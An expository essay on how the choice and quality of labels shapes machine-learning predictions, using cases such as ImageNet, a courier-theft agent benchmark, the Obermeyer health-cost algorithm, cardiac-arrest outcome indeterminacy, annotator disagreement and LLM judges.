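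Freiesleben and Zezulka apply these conditions to ImageNet. Its curators gave each picture a single label, though by one estimate about 20% of the pictures have several plausible labels. They also filtered out labels on which the workers disagreed, which raised the quality of the labels but probably also removed many of the borderline cases. If the benefits office kept only files on which its investigators agreed, its test would contain few claims like the one with the unopened letters. The model could give those claims any score without affecting its test result.

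Other researchers rebuilt the ImageNet test set by following the original procedure as closely as they could. Models did about 11% to 14% worse on the new pictures, but their ranking stayed the same. Freiesleben and Zezulka therefore accept ImageNet as evidence about which models are better at classifying images, but reject it as a measure of how often a model will be wrong in general. This compromise is sensible for engineers who want to track progress, but less useful to a caseworker who has one model and needs to know what its score of 0.90 means.

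### The courier-theft task

Usually nobody can check how far a good test result is from the truth, because the data don't include the true answers. A simulation makes this check possible. *Argo-Bench* (Tomitsuka, Raayatsanati et al., 2026) simulates a New York food-delivery company with 81 million orders in a year and gives AI agents access to the company's records. The simulator stores which couriers steal food, but the agents can't see that information.

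In one task, the agent reviews 308 couriers whom the company's risk engine first warned in the second half of the year and never deactivated. 78 of them steal orders, and the agent has to deactivate those. One version of the prompt describes how the thefts work and what they cost, and presents the engine's treatment of couriers it warned in the first half of the year as a guide to telling thieves from unlucky couriers.

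OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, at its high reasoning setting, followed this advice. It labelled a first-half courier as a thief if the engine had deactivated them or staff had confirmed a theft, then trained several kinds of classifier on those labels. On couriers from a later period, it reached an AUC of .932, so it ranked them well by the standard of those labels.

The simulator's records show what those labels were worth:

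| First-half couriers | Number | Actually thieves |
|---|---|---|
| Deactivated by the engine | 203 | 199 |
| Never deactivated | 456 | 254 |

Deactivation was excellent evidence of theft, but the engine had deactivated only 199 of the 453 thieves (44%). More than half of the couriers who kept their accounts were stealing, so an active account was poor evidence of honesty. After applying its own cost estimates and some further eligibility rules, Astra acted against one courier, who was not among the 78 targets.

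If the engine had missed thieves purely at random, a model trained on its labels would still have ranked couriers in roughly the right order, according to Blanchard and colleagues' result on class-conditional noise. But the review covered only couriers the engine had not caught, 308 in all. A model that has learned what gets a courier deactivated will probably give low scores to the kinds of thieves who escape deactivation. The test didn't reveal this because it used the same kind of label. The extra rules may also have contributed to the failure.

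A shorter version of the prompt leaves out the description of the scheme, the costs and the reference to the engine's history. Given this version, Astra at the same setting compared physical evidence about each delivery with its intended building. It deactivated 65 couriers, of whom 40 were targets, none were innocent, and 25 were what the benchmark calls neutral, meaning guilty of something the task had not asked about. Tomitsuka and colleagues tested both prompts on 47 combinations of model and reasoning effort. The average score was 8.8 out of 100 with the longer prompt and 32.0 with the shorter one. The shorter prompt improved the scores of 37 combinations and lowered those of six.

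The longer prompt had recommended the misleading labels, so the comparison doesn't show that Astra would have chosen them unprompted. The prompts also differ in three ways at once, and each combination had only one run per prompt. Tomitsuka and colleagues add that the result does not show that classifiers are worse than rules. Astra wrote in its notes that the labels were proxies and not independent proof of intent, but it still used them. A real company would have had the AUC and the note, but no list of the thieves it had missed.

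Theft in the simulation is hidden but precisely defined, so better evidence could in principle have corrected the labels. This makes it an easier case than the benefits office's.

### Why several models agree

A common way to estimate a model's uncertainty about a case is to train several models, called an ensemble, and compare their scores. The models may have different random starting settings, training samples or designs. If their scores for a claim differ, the data probably contain too few similar claims to settle its score.

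If all the models in an ensemble are trained on the same label definition, the spread of their scores doesn't reflect uncertainty about that definition. Ten models trained on *any overpayment* might give the example claim scores from 0.88 to 0.92, and ten trained on *proven intent* might give it 0.04 to 0.06. More data would narrow each range but leave the gap between them, and an office that had trained only one ensemble would not see that gap.

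Researchers often divide uncertainty into epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge and can be reduced with more data, and aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness that the inputs don't explain. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) argues that some sources of uncertainty don't fit this division. Doubt about a definition seems to be one of them, because labelling more claims under the same definition would not reduce it, and it would remain even if the inputs predicted every label perfectly.

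*Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?* (Singh and Pakrashi, 2026) compared eight image-recognition models of three designs with people who had labelled the same pictures. The pictures came from CIFAR-10H, which contains small images of animals and vehicles, and FER+, which contains faces sorted by emotion. On 50.4% of the CIFAR-10H pictures and 33.5% of the FER+ faces, all eight models chose the same label although the people had disagreed.

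The CIFAR-10H figure probably exaggerates the problem, because about 51 people labelled each picture and a single dissenting vote, which could have been a slip, counted as disagreement. The result for faces is more relevant to contested categories. At most ten people labelled each face, and whether someone looks sad or neutral may have no settled answer.

### Middling scores from overlapping classes

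The models' uncertainty in that study partly reflected ambiguity, correlating with disagreement among people at between 0.24 and 0.55. *Interpretable Uncertainty Routing Separating Emotion Ambiguity from Distribution Shift* (2026) reports a stronger correlation, 0.657, between disagreement over faces and the aleatoric part of a model's uncertainty. One could therefore object that training largely corrects the problem. If a category is unclear, people will label similar cases differently, the two classes will overlap, and log loss will push scores in the overlap towards the middle.

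Under some conditions, a model's scores can reflect doubt about the definition. Suppose half of the office's investigators count unopened letters as fraud and half do not, and the office assigns files to them at random. About half of the claims with unopened letters will be labelled fraud, and a well-trained model will score them near 0.50. This requires labels that preserve the disagreement, as individual labels do and majority votes may not, and inputs that leave out whatever explains it. If the inputs include the investigator's name, the model can learn each investigator's habits, and the same claim will score close to 1 with one investigator and close to 0 with another. If a manager has told everyone to follow the same definition, there will be no disagreement to learn from. Standardising the labels makes them more reliable but removes the only evidence of doubt available to the model.

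Even when middling scores appear, they don't distinguish doubt about the definition from doubt about the facts. If everyone agreed on the definition, but half of a group of claimants were hiding a job and nothing in the inputs set them apart from the other half, the whole group's claims would also score 0.50.

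## Different defensible labels, different people selected

An office that can open only 100 files a month opens the ones with the highest fraud scores. A new definition of fraud that lowered every score but kept the order would lead the office to open the same files, but one that moved some claimants out of the top 100 would cause others to be investigated instead. Researchers have begun to measure this effect by training models on several reasonable labels and counting the people whose treatment would change.

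### Multiplicity within one label and across several

Even with a single label, developers can usually find many models that predict it about equally well. Predictive multiplicity is how much those models disagree about individual people. To measure it, researchers find the model with the lowest average loss, then consider every model of the same type whose loss is within a small tolerance ε of the lowest. They call this group the Rashomon set.

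The disagreement can be modest. In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) used the same label to build 78 similarly accurate models predicting which people released from prison in Catalonia would return for a new crime. Two randomly chosen models gave the same prediction for a person 91% of the time, and all 78 agreed about nearly 70% of people. Earlier studies often found more disagreement. Singh and Castillo suggest that theirs was low partly because they kept only models with similar error rates across groups and required each model to lower a person's risk score for progress in rehabilitation. Data preparation can also affect disagreement. In *Data as a Lever* (2025), changing the method for filling in missing data moved the share of people affected by multiplicity from 14% to 24%.

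*Multi-Target Multiplicity* (Watson-Daniels, Barocas and colleagues, 2023) extends the idea to the choice of label. It considers an organisation that can select only a fixed number of people, κ, and picks those with the highest scores. A hospital, an employer or a tax agency choosing returns to audit might select people this way. If the number weren't fixed, two models could seem to disagree a great deal just because one flags more people.

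Their method trains a separate model for each candidate label, puts the predictions on a common scale and combines them:

combined score = α₁ × (score for label 1) + … + α_K × (score for label K)

The weights cannot be negative and must add up to 1, so using a single label is the special case in which that label has a weight of 1. Multi-target ambiguity is the share of people who are in the top κ under some choices of weights but not others. Everyone else is a stable point, selected under every choice of weights or under none.

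Suppose the benefits office can visit two of five claimants and has scored each claimant from 0 to 100 on two of its definitions.

| Claimant | Score for *any overpayment* | Score for *proven intent* | Does the office visit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 80 | Always |
| B | 85 | 30 | If *any overpayment* has a weight above about 0.69 |
| C | 60 | 85 | If *any overpayment* has a weight below about 0.69 |
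| D | 50 | 40 | Never |
| E | 20 | 10 | Never |

The ambiguity is 2/5, or 40%, because the decisions about B and C depend on the weights. A weighted average is also harder to interpret than either score alone. A caseworker can understand "likely overpayment", but a blend of overpayment and proven intent has no obvious name, and someone would have to explain the office's choice of weights.

### When cost stood for need

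The founding case is a commercial model that American health systems used to choose patients for "high-risk care management", which gives people with complex needs extra nursing and appointments. By industry estimates, tools of this kind scored about 200 million people a year. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, obtained the model's inputs and scores, and later health records, for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at one hospital. The hospital automatically flagged patients for the programme if they scored in the top 3%.

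The model's label was a patient's total medical costs for the year, which it predicted from the previous year's insurance claims, without using race as an input. Its cost predictions were well calibrated for both Black and White patients: among patients in the top 5% of scores, Black patients cost $35,541 on average and White patients $34,059. But Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score. At the cut-off for the programme, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for White patients, and worse blood tests and blood pressure readings. Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, so a model that predicted costs accurately would underestimate Black patients' needs.

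Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new models, changing only the label, and tested them on patients they had held back. The table describes the patients in the top 3% of each model's scores.

| Label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
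| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model did best on its own label, by at most 4.4 percentage points, but the share of Black patients nearly doubled between the first row and the last. A developer who compared only predictive performance would have had little reason to think the choice of label mattered.

The larger change reported in the paper's abstract, from 17.7% to 46.5%, comes from a different calculation. Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing healthier White patients above the original model's cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally sick. The result measures how far the original model was from treating equally sick people alike. Changing the label would not necessarily have as large an effect.

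Obermeyer and colleagues call cost a reasonable choice, since the programme was partly meant to save money and the rest of the industry also predicted costs. But they also cite evidence that such programmes mainly prevent medical crises and do not reduce costs overall, which favours the other two labels. Cost therefore seems defensible as a forecast of spending but much weaker as a measure of need. In Messick's terms, access to care is a source of construct-irrelevant variance. The illness label may have a milder form of the same problem, because a doctor has to diagnose a condition before it appears in the records. If Black patients are also underdiagnosed, even 26.7% may be too low.

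Watson-Daniels and colleagues applied their measure to a semi-synthetic version of these data, which Obermeyer and colleagues had released to protect patients' privacy. With total costs as the only label, a nearly optimal model could drop slightly more than 2% of the selected patients. With chronic conditions as the only label, the figure was just above 1%. Changing the weights on the three labels could change the decision for nearly 5% of patients. The paper defines the single-label figures as shares of the selected patients and the 5% as a share of all patients, so they aren't directly comparable, but a common denominator would probably widen the gap. The test used linear models on part of one dataset, so it shows that the choice of label can matter more than the choice of model, but not how often it does.

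### Ten ways to fill in an unknown outcome

In the hospital case, the candidate labels recorded different things. But people who agree on what to predict may still have to choose between labels, because some patients' outcomes are unknowable. Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Elmer (2025), in *Perils of Label Indeterminacy*, studied this problem with 2,676 patients whom doctors had resuscitated after a cardiac arrest. The aim was to predict whether a patient would regain consciousness and survive to leave hospital. Doctors had withdrawn life support from 1,650 of the patients (61.7%), who then died, so nobody can know whether they would have recovered with continued treatment.

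An international panel of 38 experts reviewed many of these deaths, and for 1,428 of them the researchers had three independent estimates of the patient's chance of recovery. The researchers then trained ten models of the same type that differed only in how they handled the unknown outcomes. Doctors often use a 1% chance of recovery as the threshold for deciding whether to continue treatment, so the table shows the share of these patients to whom each model gave a chance of 1% or less.

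| Treatment of patients with unknown outcomes | Share scored at 1% or less |
|---|---|
| Leave them out | 30.1% |
| Leave them out, but give extra weight to similar patients with known outcomes | 31.0% |
| Assume that none would have recovered | 52.0% |
| Copy the outcome of the most similar patient with a known one | 23.4% |
| Use each expert's estimate separately | 6.7% |
| Use the experts' average | 6.9% |
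| Use the most optimistic expert | 0.6% |
| Use the highest estimate, but only if the experts agree on whether the chance is above 1% | 10.9% |
| Use the estimates only if every expert put the chance at 1% or less | 43.9% |
| The same, with extra weight for similar patients with known outcomes | 42.7% |

On patients with known outcomes, the models performed almost equally well, with AUCs between 0.921 and 0.927. But for 323 of the patients with unknown outcomes (19.6%), at least one model predicted a chance of recovery of 1% or less, which Schoeffer and colleagues describe as no chance, and another predicted more than 10%. One patient's predicted chance was above 70% with the most optimistic expert's labels and below 5% with labels copied from similar patients. The models also ordered the patients differently. One model ranked 74 of them in the bottom third for recovery while another ranked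 them in the top third, so rescaling the scores could not have made the models agree.

The 19.6% figure uses the widest gap among ten methods, and the methods are not equally plausible. Assuming that none of the patients would have recovered means assuming that doctors were always right to withdraw treatment, and Schoeffer and colleagues point out that this makes little sense if the model is meant to improve those decisions. The models based on that method and on copying outcomes from similar patients conflicted in this way for 203 patients, whereas the model that left out the unknown outcomes and the one that used the experts' average did so for only two. A hospital might therefore get a much narrower spread by ruling out a few methods, but it would need medical or statistical reasons to do so, because the AUCs give no grounds for preferring one method to another.

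However, AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so other tests might have shown a difference between the models. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared two neural networks on a similar group of 2,497 patients. The first learned only from known outcomes. The second also learned to match the experts' estimates closely, and gave extra weight to known bad outcomes. On patients with known outcomes, their AUCs were 0.882 and 0.884, but their Brier scores, for which lower is better, were 0.116 and 0.407. On patients with unknown outcomes, the first network differed from the experts' average by 41 percentage points on average, and the second by 5. The second network thus agreed more with the experts but gave much worse probabilities for patients whose outcomes were known. These results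 don't show which network was right about patients with unknown outcomes, because the experts were also estimating something that nobody could observe.

### A higher court that never heard the case

Steging and Zbiegień (2025), in *Label Indeterminacy in AI & Law*, took the same approach to the European Court of Human Rights. A Chamber of seven judges hears most cases first, and a small number go to the 17-judge Grand Chamber, the court's final authority. Steging and Zbiegień wanted to predict Grand Chamber decisions on the right to a fair trial, and treated the label as unknown for every case that only a Chamber had decided. They compared nine ways of labelling those cases. They adapted most of these from Schoeffer and colleagues, replacing expert estimates with the seven judges' votes. One method kept the Chamber's decision, and another recorded a violation if even one judge had voted to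 find one.

The labelling method made a large difference to some predictions. For one case, the average score for a violation was 0.93 with one method and 0.02 with another. But the experiment is weak evidence about labels, because the test set contained only 34 Grand Chamber cases and the models predicted badly. On a scale where 0 is no better than guessing and 100 is perfect, the nine methods averaged between −6 and 23, and results varied widely from one training set to the next. Models this unstable might disagree about individual cases even if their labels were the same. Steging and Zbiegień present the experiment as an illustration, which seems the right way to read it.

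It is also debatable whether these labels are unknown. A Chamber's judgment is binding unless the Grand Chamber changes it, so a lawyer who wants to predict the binding result can use that judgment as the label for an unreferred case. The label is missing only for someone who wants to know what the Grand Chamber would have decided.

### Choosing a label, reporting the spread, or predicting something else

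An organisation with several defensible labels can choose one and justify it. This worked fairly well in the hospital case, because there was evidence about what the programme did for patients. The model's manufacturer replicated the results on about 3.7 million patients, then worked with Obermeyer and colleagues on a new label that combined health with cost. Changing only the label reduced the excess illness among Black patients at a given score by 84%.

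A convincing justification should come from the purpose of the decision, preferably before anyone has seen whom each label selects. Otherwise a developer can pick the label that favours the people they already wanted. Schoeffer and colleagues note that this sort of freedom can help developers hide deliberate discrimination. Comparing results still helps find problems. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) uses a metric called AEquity to compare the cost and illness labels on a sample of only 1,024 patients. Such a metric can help detect that a label is distorted for one group, but a smaller racial gap does not by itself show that a label measures need.

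The people who have to justify a label may not realise that anyone chose it. *FairTargetSim* (Gala, Phillips-Brown and colleagues, 2024) presents a hiring simulator for managers and others without technical training. Users write two definitions of a "good" employee by weighting five traits, such as memory and attention, and then compare the applicants each resulting model selects. The simulator somewhat exaggerates the effect of changing the definition, because it draws its "good" employees at random from the top 15% of scorers, so even two identical definitions could produce different models.

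Choosing a label is harder to justify in the cardiac-arrest case, where every method relies on assumptions that are false or that nobody can check. A developer can at least report the spread. Schoeffer and colleagues recommend testing models on the cases with known labels, comparing their predictions on the rest, and publishing the assumptions and arbitrary choices behind each set of labels. The spread can also guide decisions. When Watson-Daniels and colleagues selected the top 10% of patients, more than half of those selected were the same under every weighting, so a hospital could enrol those patients without deciding which label was best. In the five-claimant example, the office could visit A and spend its time discussing B and C.

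For disputed cases, Singh and Castillo propose giving each prisoner the lowest risk score that any of the models produces, on the principle that doubt should favour a person who faces punishment. Compared with their basic models, this rule cut the false positive rate from 43% to 28% but raised the share of reoffenders missed from 17% to 31%. They tested it with a single label, but the benefits office could apply it across definitions before referring anyone to a prosecutor. A hospital could reverse the rule and use each patient's highest score for need, though it might not have room for everyone who scores high under at least one label.

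A reported spread depends on which labels were compared. Including a foolish label widens the spread, and leaving out a serious one hides a disagreement. The spread can't be read as a probability either, so if eight of ten methods predict recovery, that does not mean the patient has an 80% chance of recovering. Labels can also agree and still be wrong. The three hospital labels all depend on records of care, so they could all miss a sick person who never saw a doctor.

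Schoeffer and colleagues favour the remaining option, predicting something less doubtful that would still help the decision-maker. Doctors could use a model to see how experts had judged similar patients, or whether those experts had agreed. The benefits office could predict whether an investigation would find an overpayment, and leave the investigator to judge intent. Developers can check such predictions against recorded facts.

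But a less doubtful label is not automatically better. Cost was probably the least doubtful label in the hospital case, since insurers record it routinely, but using it to stand for need caused the problem. So changing what the model predicts helps only if the prediction's name and use change too. Schoeffer and colleagues warn that users who don't understand the difference may gradually start deciding by whatever the model predicts. For an irreversible decision such as withdrawing life support, changing the prediction still seems the safest of the three options, provided doctors know what the score means. They would have to judge the patient's chances themselves, but they can consider information missing from the training data, such as what the family has told them.

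## Disagreement among annotators and model judges

People's judgements are often the only evidence of whether a text belongs to a category like toxicity or harm, and those judgements differ. Suppose the benefits office also wants a model to flag abusive messages to its staff, and hires annotators to label old messages. One marks "I hope you lose your job too" as abusive, and another considers it an angry complaint. Their labels would look the same whether one of them had read the message carelessly, the instructions were unclear, or the two disagreed about what staff should have to put up with.

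### Agreement beyond chance

Suppose two annotators label the same 100 messages. Each marks 10 as abusive, but only 5 messages are marked by both. They still agree on 90 messages, the 5 that both marked and the 85 that neither marked. Much of this agreement could be luck. If each had marked 10 messages at random, both would mark a given message with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 and neither would mark it with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so they would agree about 82% of the time.

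Cohen's kappa (κ) corrects for this. It divides the agreement beyond chance by the most that was possible:

κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44

A kappa of 0 means the annotators agree no more than chance would predict, and 1 means they always agree. Fleiss's kappa applies the same idea to more than two annotators. If half of the messages were abusive, 90% agreement would give a kappa of 0.80, because chance agreement would be only 50%. A kappa for a rare category is therefore hard to compare with one for a common category.

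A low kappa doesn't show what annotators disagree about. *DisaBench* (2026) tests language models for harms to disabled people. Its four annotators differed in how harmful they found the test prompts (their median ratings ranged from 2 to 4), but they ranked the categories of harm in almost the same order. When annotators labeled the models' responses "harmful" or "safe", kappa averaged only 0.31. They may have had similar ideas of harm but drawn the line between harmful and safe in different places.

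Where annotators draw the line between safe and harmful can change the main result. The annotators disagreed about 143 of the 525 responses and agreed that 17.5% of the rest were harmful. A fifth person settled the disputes and called 57 of the 143 harmful, which brought the overall rate to 23.6%. The rate would have been about 13% if this person had called all the disputed responses safe, and 40% if they had called them all harmful.

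The benefits office could easily raise its kappa with labels that are highly reliable but poor evidence of abuse. If it told annotators to mark a message only when it contains one of twenty listed swear words, they would agree on nearly every message. But they would mark "I've filled in this bloody form three times" as abuse and miss "I know which school your children go to".

Choosing the annotators can have a similar effect. *HarmThoughts* (2026) labels sentences in which language models reason towards harmful answers. Its developers tested 12 candidates on the categories and hired the 8 who scored above 60%. These annotators worked in two groups of four, which reached kappas of 0.74 and 0.80. Their agreement shows that suitable people can learn the categories, but the test had already removed those who applied them differently. The developers then had a language model label all 56,931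 sentences, using the human labels as examples.

### One truth, with errors

In 1979 Dawid and Skene published a way to use disagreement as evidence of who makes mistakes. It assumes that each message has one true label. Each annotator has a personal rate of missing abuse and a personal rate of marking harmless messages, like the flip rates *a* and *b*. Nobody knows the true labels or the rates, so the method estimates each from the other:

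1. Guess the true labels, for example by majority vote.
2. Count how often each annotator departs from the guesses, and use the counts as error rates.
3. Use the error rates to recalculate the probability that each message is abusive.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Suppose this process ends with an estimate that 20% of messages are abusive. An experienced annotator catches 90% of them and wrongly marks 5% of the rest. Two new annotators each catch 60% and wrongly mark 30%. If only the experienced annotator marks a message, the two explanations have these probabilities:

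- abusive: 0.20 × 0.90 × 0.40 × 0.40 = 0.0288
- not abusive: 0.80 × 0.05 × 0.70 × 0.70 = 0.0196

The message is therefore abusive with probability 0.0288 / (0.0288 + 0.0196), or about 60%, although the majority voted the other way.

The multiplication is valid only if the annotators' errors are independent once the true label is known. Annotators who share a definition, like the investigators taught by the same manager, break this assumption. The method then treats their definition as the truth, and labelling more messages would not correct this.

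In their 2015 article *Truth is a lie*, Lora Aroyo and Chris Welty rejected the assumption of a single truth, and Barbara Plank later took a similar position. Researchers now call differences among annotators' labels "human label variation". *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) explains that, on this view, annotators can reach different but equally defensible interpretations because they differ in perspective, experience, knowledge or values. Correcting those differences discards information about how people understand the category.

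The view that disagreement reflects annotators' perspectives fits toxicity better than Dawid and Skene's view does, but it can't be true of every disagreement, because annotators sometimes click the wrong button.

### Item, annotator, moment and personal truth

Chew and colleagues try to fit both views into one model. They start with the usual model of measurement, a true value plus an error, as with the ruler readings of height. In labelling, the true value belongs to the message:

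label = μ_j + ε_ijt

Here μ_j is the truth about message *j*, and ε_ijt is the error that annotator *i* makes on occasion *t*. Chew and colleagues split the error into three parts:

ε_ijt = β_j + ρ_i + σ_ijt

- *Item difficulty* (β_j) affects everyone. The sentence "There is a bird in a cage that can talk" could mean that the bird talks or that the cage does.
- *Annotator tendency* (ρ_i) stays with a person across items. An annotator without medical knowledge may repeatedly reject true medical claims.
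- *Momentary error* (σ_ijt) comes and goes. A tired annotator may get a question wrong after answering it correctly the day before.

The sum of these terms represents a hidden tendency to label correctly, not the label itself, because labels are categories. A logistic curve turns this tendency into a probability, so each term multiplies the odds of a correct label by some factor. If the odds are normally 8 to 1, and a difficult message and a careless annotator each halve them, they fall to 2 to 1.

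So far there is still one truth per message. In the last step, Chew and colleagues let the truth differ between people:

μ_ij = μ_j + δ_ij

The new term, δ_ij, represents a lasting difference in how annotator *i* interprets message *j*. In one of the paper's examples, one annotator always finds the remark "You're being ridiculous" offensive and another never does. Each confirms that view later, so neither has made an error. In another example, "Whatever you say, boss", both annotators consider sarcasm offensive, but one keeps failing to notice it, which is an error by that annotator's own standard.

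In both examples, one annotator says "offensive" and the other says "not offensive". To tell the examples apart, the office would have to ask its annotators whether they stand by their labels.

### The test on VariErr

The VariErr dataset comes from two rounds of annotation by the same four people. In the first, they read 500 pairs of sentences, decided whether the second sentence in each pair followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither, and explained each answer. Two months later, they judged whether each label and explanation made sense, including their own, without knowing who had written which.

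Chew and colleagues first assumed that each item had one correct label and counted any departure from the consensus as an error. Errors varied mostly between items (variance 0.55), and much less between annotators (0.09) or rounds (0.05). The odds of an error were nine times as high for ambiguous items as for other items. However, the researchers had used the pattern of annotations to identify the ambiguous items, so part of this association results from how they chose them.

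They then counted a label as an error only if the annotator later rejected it. The variance between items nearly disappeared, while the variance between annotators rose to 1.41. The odds of error for ambiguous items were now 0.68 times those for other items. Annotators apparently found their own readings of these items coherent even when others disagreed. But with only four annotators, one unusually self-critical person could account for much of the variance between them.

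To help developers choose between one shared truth and several, Chew and colleagues propose a diagnostic that examines who accepts whose labels. They applied it to 7,710 such judgements:

| Source of variation in acceptance | Variance | What a large value would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Item | 0.94 | Some items confuse everyone |
| Person judging the label | 1.16 | Some people are stricter than others |
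| Person who gave the label | 0.02 | Some people's labels are less convincing to everyone |
| Particular pair of people | 0.23 | Some people share an interpretation |

If item variance is much larger than the other variance components, the labels behave as though each item has one correct answer, so the developer should clarify the items and instructions and train on the consensus. If variance between labellers and between pairs is much larger than item variance, items probably have several correct answers, so the developer should keep each person's labels.

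Chew and colleagues conclude that VariErr is closer to having several truths, but the evidence is mixed by their own criterion. Item variance is four times the pair variance, and variance between labellers is almost zero. Variance between judges is the largest, but a strict judge may agree with everyone about the right label and expect a better explanation. Chew and colleagues say that most tasks will probably be hybrids, and that agreement within pairs is "evidence toward, not a proof of" several truths. Two people might agree because they had the same training or use the same bad shortcut. The diagnostic still seems useful to the benefits office, which could ask its annotators to review each other's labels and reasons a month later.

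### Soft labels and juries

A developer can preserve the disagreement by training on soft labels. If seven of ten annotators mark a message as abusive, its soft label is 0.7. A model trained on such labels can give a score of 0.7, meaning that about 70% of people like these annotators would call the message abusive.

A different group of annotators might vote differently. Gordon and colleagues proposed jury learning to address this by modelling annotators individually. The developer predicts how different people would label a new message and decides whose predicted votes to count. Suppose the model predicts that 80% of caseworkers and 30% of claimants would call a message abusive. A jury with equal numbers of each gives a score of 0.55. If three quarters of the jurors are claimants, the score is 0.43, and the message falls below a threshold of 0.5. The office can see that its choice of jurors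 affects the result, but it still has to justify that choice.

Vote counts don't record why annotators disagree, so confusion and principled disagreement can produce the same score. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, distinguish disagreements over safety labels caused by misunderstanding of the task, ambiguity in the policy, and differences in values. Better training helps with misunderstandings and clearer wording helps with ambiguity, but differences in values require a decision about whose views to include.

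To find out why annotators disagreed, one study trained a simple model on each annotator's labels, which produces readable rules such as "unsafe if the assistant changes the subject after a false claim". The study used DICES, a dataset of 350 conversations with a language model, each rated by 123 people. Annotators had to rate the safety of the assistant's reply, but some labelled a conversation unsafe because the user had been hostile, even when the reply was harmless. Others objected when the assistant avoided a harmful topic without refusing to discuss it, which the instructions neither allowed nor forbade.

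Demographic groups also differed in which replies they considered safe. In one conversation, the user claimed that the Earth is flat, and the assistant replied kindly and asked about Mount Everest. Millennial annotators considered the reply unsafe, while older annotators were more likely to accept it. For most groups, there were rules that identified replies the group considered unsafe but the overall majority considered safe. Oesterling and colleagues warn against using these patterns to predict what any individual thinks.

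The rules only suggest why annotators disagree. Annotators who reacted to hostile users had probably misread the task, but someone who thinks an assistant should end a conversation with a hostile user might produce similar labels. Oesterling and colleagues also admit that ambiguity and differences in values are hard to separate, because clarifying a policy often means taking a side.

A form that requires a single label can also hide why annotators split. If ten annotators split five to five over the label "abusive", they may hold firm and opposite views, or all ten may think both labels are reasonable and have picked one because they had to. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, recommend asking for a response set, which is every label the annotator considers reasonable. Five annotators will include "abusive" in their sets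 if the ten hold firm views, and all ten will if they find both labels reasonable. An earlier version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), proves that forced choices don't contain enough information to recover the response sets, even if nobody makes a mistake. The exception is a form with an option for every possible set, including "both are reasonable".

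### Language models as annotators

Developers increasingly use language models to label data, and call them judges when they rate other models' output. A model can label the same text several times at little cost, and its answers often agree. In *Towards Consistent Detection of Cognitive Distortions*, Sharma, Agarwal and Sirts (2025) hoped that these consistent labels would improve on human ones for a subjective task. A cognitive distortion is a habit of biased thinking, such as "I failed this interview, I'll never get a job". Two human annotators had agreed on only 33.7% of the texts they both labelled, while five runs of GPT-4 reached a kappa of 0.78.

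Models trained on GPT-4's labels also did better on held-out texts than models trained on the human labels. But each model was tested on labels from the same source as its training labels, so the result shows that GPT-4's labels were easier to predict, not that they were more accurate. Sharma and colleagues then gave three psychology experts 101 texts on which GPT-4 and the human annotators disagreed. The experts preferred each source's labels almost equally often and agreed little with one another (kappa = 0.20).

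In one text, a mother describes her five-year-old daughter hearing voices. In one set-up, GPT-4 found "personalization" (taking undue responsibility for events) in all five runs, while GPT-4o, with the same prompt and settings, found no distortion in any of its five. Sharma and colleagues defend consistency across runs as a first step towards validity, and suggest that the texts often say too little about people's thoughts for anyone to identify a distortion, which would limit human annotators as well as models. Developers also can't assume that judges will be consistent. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, found that judges can give the same text different ratings on different runs.

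Developers usually validate a model judge by comparing its ratings with people's. Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025), in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, object that this check is only as good as the human ratings, and that the judge may not have been given the same question as the human raters. In SummEval, a standard set of human ratings of summaries, "fluency" meant that individual sentences were well written and grammatical. Of three later papers that used SummEval to test judges, one gave the judge no definition of fluency and another wrote its own. The papers also changed the rating scale or the procedure. Chehbouni and colleagues cite evidence that even when the prompt defines a criterion, judges' ratings often don't follow that definition.

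Guerdan and colleagues show that forced choices can also favour the wrong judge. Suppose people consider both labels reasonable for 30 of 100 messages, but choose "not abusive" when they have to pick one. A judge that rates only "not abusive" as reasonable for those 30 messages will match them. A second judge that rates the same labels as reasonable as people do, but picks "abusive" when forced to choose between them, will disagree with people on all 30. If the office wants to catch every message that a reasonable person might call abusive, it needs the second judge, even though that judge agrees less with people's forced choices.

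In experiments with 11 rating tasks and 9 commercial models, the standard approach selected judges that performed as much as 31% worse than those selected with response sets, though the gap was usually smaller. The earlier version uses a dataset of online comments that combined "not toxic" and "hard to say" into one answer. If none of the people who gave that answer would also have accepted "toxic", Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the best judge, matching 61% of the human decisions, while Mistral Small matched only 6%. If 40% of them would have accepted "toxic", Claude matched 42% of the decisions and Mistral Small matched all of them. The recorded answers can't show which assumption is right.

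### "Harmful" and "deceptive" in safety data

Developers rely heavily on labels for contested categories such as "unsafe" to teach models what to refuse and to build filters. Oesterling and colleagues had five language models label replies about drugs and weapons as safe or unsafe. Each pair of models disagreed on roughly 10% to 20% of the replies, including pairs from the same model family.

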